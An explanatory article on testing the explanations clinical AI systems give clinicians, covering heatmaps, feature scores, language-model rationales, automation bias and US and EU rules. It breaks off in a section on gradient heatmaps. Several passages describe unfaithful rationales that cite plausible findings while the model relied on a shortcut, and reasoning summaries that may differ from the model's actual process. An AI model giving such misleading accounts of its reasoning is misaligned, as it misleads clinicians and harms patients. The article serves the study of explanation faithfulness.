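# Testing the explanations that clinical AI systems give to clinicians

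## What clinicians are shown, and what a test of it could measure

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that advise clinicians about individual patients, for example on a likely diagnosis or the right dose of a drug. Many now use machine learning, in which a model learns from past cases how to turn a scan or a patient record into a prediction. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that most of the best-performing models are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how they produce an output. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which in this field means anything shown with an AI recommendation to give the reason for it, whether a coloured picture, a list of numbers or a paragraph of text.

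The explanation is a second output alongside the recommendation, and either can be wrong when the other is right. Testing the recommendation's accuracy therefore doesn't test the explanation. Testing the explanation separately requires first deciding what a good one would be.

In an invented example, an 82-year-old woman reaches an emergency department in acute respiratory failure, unable to keep enough oxygen in her blood. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics to drain excess fluid, and COPD with bronchodilators to open the airways. An AI system labels her as having pneumonia. Clinicians often get such cases wrong. In a study that the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*,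 hospital clinicians working without AI diagnosed such patients correctly about 73 percent of the time. *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis*, citing earlier research, reports that between one-third and almost one-half of elderly inpatients with these conditions receive improper treatment in the emergency department.

### Three formats

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the regions of an image that are estimated to have most influenced the model's output. For patients with respiratory failure, the Michigan researchers showed clinicians the chest X-ray and the model's rating for pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which on one X-ray was a yellow patch over the lung that faded to green and blue at the edges. The physicians in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* could switch the heatmap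 on and off over an X-ray that carried a severity score.

Software computes a heatmap after the model has made its prediction. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, estimates how much the score for "pneumonia" would change with a small change in each area of the network's internal map of the image, and colours the areas where the effect is largest. The X-ray model that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built for *Fool Me Once?* has an internal map of only 7 by 7 cells, so its heatmaps can point to a region of the lung but hardly to a fine structure inside it. The colour also doesn't show what in the region mattered, since consolidation, the filling of air spaces that suggests pneumonia, can lie in the same place as fluid from a failing heart.

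Feature attribution scores each patient variable by how much it raised or lowered the model's output. A screen for the example patient might show "Pneumonia: 78%" above a set of bars: temperature 38.7 °C, +14; white-cell count, +9; age, +6; swollen ankles, −5. (The numbers are made up.) CareNet, a real model for similar patients, sorts breathless people at triage into acute heart failure, worsening COPD, pneumonia and other conditions, before any blood test or X-ray. Its developers ranked 1,596 variables by their diagnostic ability. That ranking describes the model across a whole population, but the clinician needs scores for the individual patient.

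How such scores come about depends on the model. In logistic regression, a simple statistical method, the prediction is a sum:

log-odds of pneumonia = b₀ + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × white-cell count + …

Her temperature contributes the term b₁ × temperature, so the explanation is part of the calculation that produced the prediction. A neural network contains no such term. LIME, a common method for explaining black boxes, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores. Hildt points out that the simple model only approximates the network and may not represent its inner workings accurately. In one study she discusses, LIME marked partly different brain regions for three networks that graded dementia from MRI scans, although each network was more than 82 percent accurate. The networks may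 have used different regions, or some of the approximations may have been poor, and comparing the marked images cannot show which.

A rationale is an explanation in words, usually from a language model. Kayser and colleagues showed participants a chest X-ray, some context about the patient, the AI's advice (such as "Pneumonia") and a short text about the evidence in the image. Participants then chose between "not present", "maybe present" and "definitely present". The model had learned to write the explanations from routine radiology reports, which describe the location, size and severity of a finding. The network first picked the label, and the text generator then received that label together with the image data, so the text could not have influenced the diagnosis.

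Kayser and colleagues nonetheless class this design as self-explaining. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on how to evaluate explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue, however, that a claim that a model is interpretable by design is unverified until someone tests it. They also argue that a generator that learns from human explanations will produce convincing text with no guarantee that it reflects the decision.

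### The text on the screen and the working behind it

Large language models can also write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. The reasoning text that users see is often a different, shorter text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells programmers that the reasoning they receive is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and that many of its models return no reasoning text by default. According to Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users also see only summaries of the reasoning from o3 and o4-mini, two of the company's earlier reasoning models.

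A hospital product built on such a model may display the summary. It may also send a second request asking the model to justify a label it has already given. Suppose the example patient's screen reads: "Pneumonia is likely, given consolidation in the right lower lobe, fever and a raised white-cell count." The model first computed the label and perhaps wrote a chain of thought, and a further process turned this into one sentence. Content can drop out or change at each stage, and a tester who has only the sentence cannot tell where.

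### Four properties of an explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the model's output. The sentence about the example patient is faithful if the consolidation, the fever and the white-cell count produced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation always loses information by approximating a more complicated process, and a strict standard would fail every method. Some researchers also call a text faithful when it stays true to the material the user supplied, here the patient's record. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers not to confuse the two meanings. The second belongs under medical correctness below.

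Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation is medically correct if its statements are true, both about the patient (there is consolidation in the right lower lobe) and about medicine (consolidation with fever suggests pneumonia). It is useful if clinicians make better decisions with it than with the recommendation alone.

An explanation can have any of these properties and lack another. On medical correctness, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be objectively right about the task but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which a plausible rationale hides a bad model. A language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white-cell count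 and serotonin, which reassures the physician, but the prediction actually depends on which day of the week the appointment falls.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The Michigan team trained a model to predict patients' age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, where signs of age appear. The heatmap was a fairly faithful account of the model but an absurd reason to diagnose pneumonia. Agarwal and colleagues argue that clinical systems need faithful explanations even when they are implausible, because a clinician can then see that the model used the wrong features and discount its advice.

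An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that reads text and highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights never describe the model's process. Any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right will have this effect.

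### Right and wrong answers, true and false reasons

At the bedside, these properties combine with the accuracy of the recommendation. In the table, the AI labels the example patient as having pneumonia, and the patient has either pneumonia or heart failure. The findings in the rationale may be true or false, and they may or may not have determined the label. If they didn't, the model relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Here the shortcut is low bone density, a sign of age that the model has learned to associate with pneumonia.

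| Her illness | Findings in the rationale | Basis of the label | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (label right) | True | The findings | Small. The clinician may stop looking and miss heart failure alongside the infection. |
| Pneumonia (label right) | True | Bone density | None to her. The clinician's trust grows, and the next frail patient with heart failure gets antibiotics. |
| Pneumonia (label right) | False: an old scar passes for consolidation | The findings | The clinician recognises the scar, rejects the correct label and delays antibiotics. |
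| Pneumonia (label right) | False: the X-ray shows no such consolidation | Bone density | The same delay, or a false finding copied into her notes. |
| Heart failure (label wrong) | True, but they fit both illnesses | The findings | Real findings make a good case for the wrong disease, and she goes without diuretics. |
| Heart failure (label wrong) | True, but they fit both illnesses | Bone density | The same wrong treatment. A later inquiry studies the cited findings and never discovers the shortcut. |
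| Heart failure (label wrong) | False: fluid passes for consolidation | The findings | A clinician who checks the X-ray can catch the error. One who does not gives antibiotics. |
| Heart failure (label wrong) | False: the X-ray shows no such consolidation | Bone density | A check still exposes the false finding, but engineers then look for the fault in the wrong place. |

The clinician may see the same words whether the system based its label on the findings or on bone density. If the stated findings are true, the clinician cannot detect an unfaithful rationale by reading it more carefully or comparing it with the X-ray. An unfaithful rationale does harm mostly when people use it to draw conclusions about the next patient or about how to repair the system.

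This is why a right answer for a wrong reason matters even though nobody is hurt. An accuracy test counts it as a success, and so does an expert who checks the rationale against the X-ray. The model will keep succeeding as long as old patients in respiratory failure mostly have pneumonia. In a hospital where more of them have heart failure, it will start to fail, and its rationales will look as good as before. A faithful explanation would at least give clinicians a warning, though they may not act on it. The Michigan heatmap marked bone in a patient without pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

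Kayser and colleagues tested part of this grid by crossing right and wrong advice with more and less correct explanations. They called correct explanations of wrong advice "misleading" and incorrect explanations of right advice "confusing". They split explanations at the median of the radiologists' ratings, so one counted as "correct" could still contain errors. They also noticed that explanations of wrong advice were usually much less correct, so a wrong label with a wholly true rationale is probably less common in practice than the grid suggests.

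### Following and overriding the AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, such as giving antibiotics to a woman with heart failure because the screen shows "pneumonia". It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, if the AI does not flag heart failure, nobody may order the ultrasound scan that would have found it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites evidence of both kinds of error: readers became less accurate when an AI suggestion was wrong and when the AI missed a cancer.

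Clinicians can also err in the other direction and ignore good advice. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen of a model that analysed emergency calls as they came in and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more than those who did not. Both the lack of explanations and the many false alarms may have discouraged dispatchers from acting on the alerts, but no study has examined the dispatchers' reasons.

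Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. How often clinicians agree with the AI does not measure this. Kayser and colleagues set their AI to be right in 70 percent of cases, so a participant who always agreed would have scored 70 percent without looking at an X-ray. Sánchez describes a working habit that might lead to appropriate reliance, in which clinicians think of possible diagnoses before looking at the AI's answer, weigh that answer alongside the other evidence, and investigate further if the two conflict. This is a conceptual framework, and Sánchez does not claim to have shown that it helps patients.

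### Which evidence can measure which property

Testing faithfulness requires testing the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judges, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out using better decisions by users as evidence, as their punctuation example shows. That leaves intervention, such as an ablation test, in which a researcher removes something the explanation cites, such as the white-cell count in the patient's record, and checks whether the model's label changes. If the label stays the same, the count was not necessary, although the model may have used it and had enough other evidence to give the same label without it. If the label changes, that alone does not prove the explanation faithful, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) caution in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language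 Models*. Such tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Grading medical correctness requires experts. In Kayser and colleagues' study, three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct, using a seven-point scale. Jiang and colleagues observe that graders who work from a checklist can verify what a rationale states, but not why the model stated it. Plausibility is easier to measure, because researchers can ask readers how convincing they find an explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) accepts user studies as a measure of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

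To measure usefulness, researchers have to compare clinicians who see the recommendation and the explanation with clinicians who see only the recommendation. Some of the recommendations must be wrong, so that researchers can see whether clinicians override them. Most such experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or recorded cases with no patient waiting. Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not fully reproduce working conditions or show how the use of explanations changes over time. Observation in hospitals can show whether clinicians open an explanation and what they do next, but without a comparison group it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Legal and philosophical arguments can inform which of the four properties a developer or hospital should have to demonstrate, but they don't measure any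 of them.

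## Why explanations are required, and the dispute over testing them

Lawmakers can require that an explanation exist, that it be accurate, or that it help clinicians make better decisions. American and European rules mostly impose the first requirement. None of them expressly requires developers to check, by an ablation test or any other method, that the stated reasons produced the output.

### When American software escapes device regulation

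In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. As the FDA (2026) explains in its guidance on the law, a program stays outside device regulation only if its developer intends it to meet four criteria:

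1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, for example symptoms, test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and so not rely primarily on it.

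Under Criterion 4, software must explain its recommendations to qualify for exemption. The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. The agency says clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to the patient, for instance which of the patient's results matched which line of a guideline. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

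One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a woman's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly labelled its purpose and intended users. The FDA would still call it a device, because the clinician cannot tell which parts of the record the program considers, has no details on whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, and is not told the key variables behind the recommendation. Feature attribution is the usual way to provide information about those variables.

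The FDA used to be stricter about programs that give a single answer. The previous version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), excluded programs that give a risk score for a specific disease from the exemption. One reason it gave was automation bias, since a clinician who sees one answer instead of a list is more likely to accept it without weighing other information. The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include a program that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and one that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

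Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changed. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because the FDA kept many of its policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the agency made them without asking for public comment. The revision matters for explanations because more single-answer products can reach clinicians without FDA review, so patient safety depends more on the text on the screen. The FDA also asks for somewhat less in that text. In 2022 it wanted a summary of the logic or methods behind the recommendations. It now wants a summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic, and it warns developers against information overload.

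No explanation could exempt the software in the example of the 82-year-old woman with respiratory failure. A program that reads her X-ray analyses an image, so it is a device with or without a heatmap or written explanation. Much of the research on heatmaps concerns products of this kind. A program that used only her temperature, blood count and history would not be a device on that ground, but it would still fail Criterion 4, because the FDA holds that clinicians making a time-critical decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Criterion 4 therefore matters mostly for non-urgent advice based on records and test results.

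The FDA expects recommendations to be based on inputs that omit nothing material, but it describes no check that the variables shown on the screen are the ones that affected the output. In the guidance's only sentence on testing how explanations affect clinicians, the agency says that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases". Such testing could show that clinicians find and understand the information without showing whether they reject wrong advice.

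### Transparency and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Negotiators kept that classification when they amended the Act in 2026, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

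Article 13 requires a developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be correct and clear, and must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. Because of that qualification, a developer whose system has no such ability has nothing to describe. Article 13 also prescribes no format for explaining a single case.

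Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly with the available tools, and override it. This comes closer than the American rules to requiring appropriate reliance, since clinicians can hardly oversee a system if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. But the developer only has to enable oversight. The Act does not set how often clinicians must catch errors or specify an experiment to measure it.

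Article 86 gives people who believe that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems that triage emergency patients or classify emergency calls, as the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest model did, but most diagnostic devices are high-risk by the Act's other route and fall outside the right. A hospital could also answer such a request without knowing why the model made its suggestion, for example by saying "the software suggested pneumonia, and Dr A agreed after examining you".

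The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the developers' duties, but because it covers only listed high-risk systems, it most naturally follows the December 2027 date.

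Device makers will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations, which MedTech Europe, an industry association, identifies as a main result of the negotiations in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026). This could still change, because Taylor Wessing describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device regulations the primary framework.

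### A transparency rule for American health records, and its repeal

Another American rule, known as HTI-1, covered predictive tools inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In HTI-1, ONC (2024) rewrote the certification criterion for what it calls decision support interventions. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool such as a sepsis alert had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these as who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data it learned from, its performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to apply risk management. The government wanted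 clinicians to be able to judge an algorithm's validity, effectiveness and safety, according to the announcement in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

The attributes describe a model as a whole. A clinician might learn from them that a pneumonia model performs poorly in frail patients, but not why it gave a particular patient a certain label.

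On 28 October 2026, ONC published its HTI-5 rule, which removes every source-attribute requirement and the risk-management duties for predictive tools, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports. The old requirements and duties apply until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* noted that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change.

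ONC did ask whether the disclosures worked, but only to decide whether to keep them. One clear weakness in its evidence is that the developers who reported low use also bore the cost of compliance. Even if few clinicians on the wards read the disclosures, the committees that buy hospital software may have used them. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians objected that the repeal shifts the work of vetting AI onto them, and ONC has said that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). HTI-5 also loosens a requirement that bears more directly on whether a display works. Under the certification criterion on safety-enhanced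 design, developers will attest that they comply and will no longer have to conduct and report summative testing, in which users test the finished product.

| Rule | Must an explanation exist? | Must it be accurate? | Must it be shown to work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, Criterion 4 | Yes, if the software is to stay outside device regulation | Sound inputs and sources; no faithfulness test | Usability testing "in some cases" |
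| EU, Article 13 | Instructions for use must; a reason for each case need not | The instructions must be correct | No |
| EU, Article 14 | Only as one possible means of oversight | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly | Oversight must be effective, with no set measure |
| EU, Article 86 | Yes, on request, for listed systems | It must be "clear and meaningful" | No |
| US certification, to 28 December 2026 | Facts about the model, none about the case | Developers must review the information every year | No |
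| US certification, afterwards | No | No | No |

### Explanations as a way to catch errors

Most of these rules rest on the hope that clinicians who see the reason for a recommendation can tell when it is wrong. An accuracy figure is not enough for this, because knowing that a model is right for 90 percent of patients doesn't help a clinician identify the patients for whom it is wrong. Clinicians also have information that the model lacks. They may know that a shadow on the X-ray was there five years ago, or that a patient's white-cell count is high because of steroids. If the explanation shows that the model relied on the shadow or the count, the clinician can discount its advice. *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Amann et al., 2020) goes further, arguing that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values of medicine.

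The best-known catch of this kind comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. As Caruana and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule fit the data because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent home people who badly needed treatment. The researchers feared that their neural network, which was more accurate but not readable, had learned the same pattern, and they judged it too risky to use on patients.

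Researchers caught that error while studying the whole model, with time to do so. A clinician looking at the output for one patient can catch such an error only if the explanation is faithful enough to expose the bad reason and looks different when the advice is wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that difference. Suppose that the AI is right in 70 percent of cases, and that a clinician finds its explanation convincing in 90 percent of the right cases and 60 percent of the wrong ones. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the AI is right is

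(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 78%.

After an unconvincing explanation, the chance that the AI is right falls from 70 to 37 percent, which is a good reason to look again. But if the explanations are convincing 90 percent of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, the chance stays at 70 percent after either a convincing or an unconvincing one. The clinician then learns nothing about this patient from the explanation but may well feel surer.

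That is the main reply to the error-catching argument, and it has some experimental support. In the Michigan team's trial of deliberately biased models, published in *JAMA*, heatmaps did not protect clinicians from the bad advice. Defenders of explanations can answer that the trial is evidence only against heatmaps of that type, not against better explanations. That is fair, but it implies that somebody has to test each kind of explanation before relying on it.

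### Validation in place of explanation

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reject explanations of individual predictions as a safeguard. They point out that a heatmap over a lung leaves the viewer to decide what the model found there, and that people tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. Explanations can also fail, and developers don't report performance figures for them as they do for the model. The three authors still see a use for explanation methods in work on the model as a whole, such as troubleshooting and audit. For decisions about individual patients, they would rely on thorough validation on the developer's own data and at other hospitals, and they warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

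Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a related case in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. They criticise explaining a black box by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs, as LIME does. Readers of the second model learn a rule that roughly reproduces the black box's outputs and mistake it for knowledge of how the black box produced them, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding". They add that such explanations can change when the input barely does, and that an after-the-fact rationalisation is a poor basis for holding anyone accountable. They want regulators to concentrate on safety and effectiveness, ask for clinical trials of more AI products, and pay attention to how people use these products.

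London (2019) makes the philosophical argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled account of why it helps. This was justified because experience and trials showed the benefit. In London's view, medicine's causal theories are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so requiring explanations can lead people to favour a plausible story over a measured result. For example, certain drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and the theory of the time suggested that this would save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on placebo.

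The comparison with drugs is limited because an aspirin tablet is the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on the local scanners, record-keeping habits and mix of patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis alert at Michigan's university hospital. They measured an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Supporters of validation can fairly claim this as a success, since a validation study exposed the problem and no explanation did. But the case also shows that hospitals can run a tool for a long time before anyone publishes an independent check, and during that time a faithful explanation might be the only warning clinicians get.

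A drug trial tests the treatment as patients receive it, so London's analogy also has a consequence that he did not draw. If a product displays an explanation that changes what clinicians do, the explanation is part of the treatment, and a study of the algorithm's accuracy does not test it. Anyone who takes validation seriously should either remove the explanation or include it in the trial. Babic and colleagues' interest in how people use these products also supports this conclusion.

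### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every respect for every patient, it would be the same model, and the hospital could use it instead of the black box. If it disagrees with the black box for some patients, clinicians don't know which ones.

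Her alternative is a model simple enough to read. She disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy, at least for data in which each variable has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She argues that finite data usually allow many different models that predict about equally well. When that set is large, it probably contains a readable model, and developers who look hard enough can find it. She proposes that nobody deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require anyone selling a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

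Medicine has working examples, such as 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients that Rudin helped to develop. Struck and colleagues (2017) published it in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. A clinician adds up points for six features, five from the brain-wave recording and one from the patient's history. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5 percent, and each further point raises the risk. The model is just this sum, so a clinician who doubts one feature can subtract its points and see the new risk at once.

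But a specialist has to read the features off the recording before anyone can add them up, so the readable model leaves out the hard perceptual work. A chest X-ray is stored as pixels, and a patient's history often as free text, not as ready-made features. For images, Rudin points to networks that justify a label by comparing part of the picture with a stored training example. But the network computes that resemblance internally, and a radiologist may not see the same resemblance. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that interpretability by design is only a claim until someone tests it, and that applies here too.

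Readability may also fail to help the reader. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked some 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. However, they were no better at following it when that would have helped, and they were worse at spotting its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were lay people estimating prices, so the result may not apply to clinicians, but it does refute the assumption that a faithful, simple explanation must improve decisions.

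In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its training data or to help clinicians and machines decide well together. He compares after-the-fact explanation, reliance on proven performance, and interpretability by design, and considers the last the most promising. If opacity matters only for these reasons, however, simplicity has no value of its own, and Rudin's proposal requires evidence that interpretable models transfer better between hospitals or lead to better decisions.

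### Rationales as clinical claims

London, Rudin, Ghassemi and Babic all wrote before hospitals had language models that could produce a fluent paragraph about any patient. Such a paragraph can make false claims, a problem that a heatmap largely avoids. The sentence about consolidation, fever and a raised white-cell count could be wrong, and a clinician may copy the consolidation into the notes, where the next doctor will read it as a finding.

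There is a respectable argument for setting aside faithfulness, meaning whether a rationale describes the model's inner process. A clinician who asks "why pneumonia?" usually wants grounds for believing that the patient has pneumonia, not the causal history of a computer's output. Medicine treats people this way too. Consultants cannot see into a junior doctor's head, so they judge her case presentation by whether the findings are real and the argument is sound. Even her own account of her reasoning could be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong accounts of what had influenced their behaviour. On this view, a tester should treat the rationale as a set of clinical claims and check them as one would check a radiology report.

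The FDA's guidance offers a partial precedent. The agency may exercise enforcement discretion for a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a guideline-based diagnosis. If the program generates the findings from the image, the FDA treats it as a device. By that logic, if a network processes an X-ray and its rationale reports consolidation, the rationale is itself a diagnostic output, even if the developer presents it as background to the label.

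Checking whether the findings in a rationale are true cannot reveal that the model based its label on a shortcut such as bone density. Supporters of testing claims can reply that reading explanations was never a good way to find shortcuts, and that engineers should instead test the model on patients in whom the shortcut does not predict the disease. This works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and a faithful explanation might have given the first clue to the others.

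A rationale can also omit important facts, such as the swollen ankles and the history of heart failure, even when every sentence in it is true. Checking for falsehoods would miss this, so graders also have to ask what a competent colleague would have mentioned, and experts will disagree about that more than about whether a finding is present. Experts cannot grade every rationale that a hospital's software writes. They can grade a sample to get an error rate for the product, but, as with any validation figure, the clinician will still be unsure about the patient in front of her.

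### The facts on which the dispute turns

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much explanation a patient is owed, but much of it depends on things researchers can measure.

- **Whether explanations look worse when the AI is wrong.** The error-catching argument needs this to be true. Kayser and colleagues' observation that explanations of wrong advice were usually less correct is encouraging, but clinicians also have to notice the difference while they work.
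- **How often the stated reasons are the ones that determined the output.** If after-the-fact explanations turn out to be mostly faithful, "ersatz understanding" is too harsh a name for what they provide, and Rudin's case for abandoning black boxes weakens.
- **Whether clinicians override more wrong advice, without rejecting more good advice, than they do with the recommendation alone.** A clear yes would undercut Ghassemi and colleagues even if the explanations were imperfect. A clear no would leave the FDA's Criterion 4 and much of Article 14 resting on a mechanism that does not operate.
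- **What a readable model costs in accuracy on scans and free text.** Rudin's argument is at its best for tables of meaningful variables, and a large loss elsewhere would mean more missed diagnoses in exchange for clarity.
- **How well performance at one hospital predicts performance at the next.** The better the prediction, the less anyone needs explanations as an alarm.
- **How often rationales contain false or one-sided claims, and whether a true but unfaithful rationale makes clinicians trust the AI more with the next patient.** If trust does carry over in this way, checking the claims is not enough, and a developer would have to test faithfulness too.

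## Computer tests of heatmaps and feature scores

Researchers test whether a heatmap or a set of feature scores is faithful by changing the model or the patient's data and recomputing the explanation. The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly used convolutional networks, the standard image models of those years. The conclusions such a test can support depend on what the software calculates.

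### From a gradient to a heatmap

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score changes as each pixel changes. Suppose a network takes the X-ray of the 82-year-old woman with respiratory failure and produces a score F for pneumonia. The software then takes four steps:

1. It runs the X-ray through the network and records F.
2. It keeps the network's weights (the numbers learned in training) fixed and works backwards through the layers. For every pixel x this gives the derivative ∂F/∂x, or how much F would change with a very small change in that pixel's brightness.
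3. It drops the minus signs. For a colour image, it also keeps only the largest of the red, green and blue values, as *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes.
4. It converts the results to colours, often hides all but the highest, and lays them over the X-ray.

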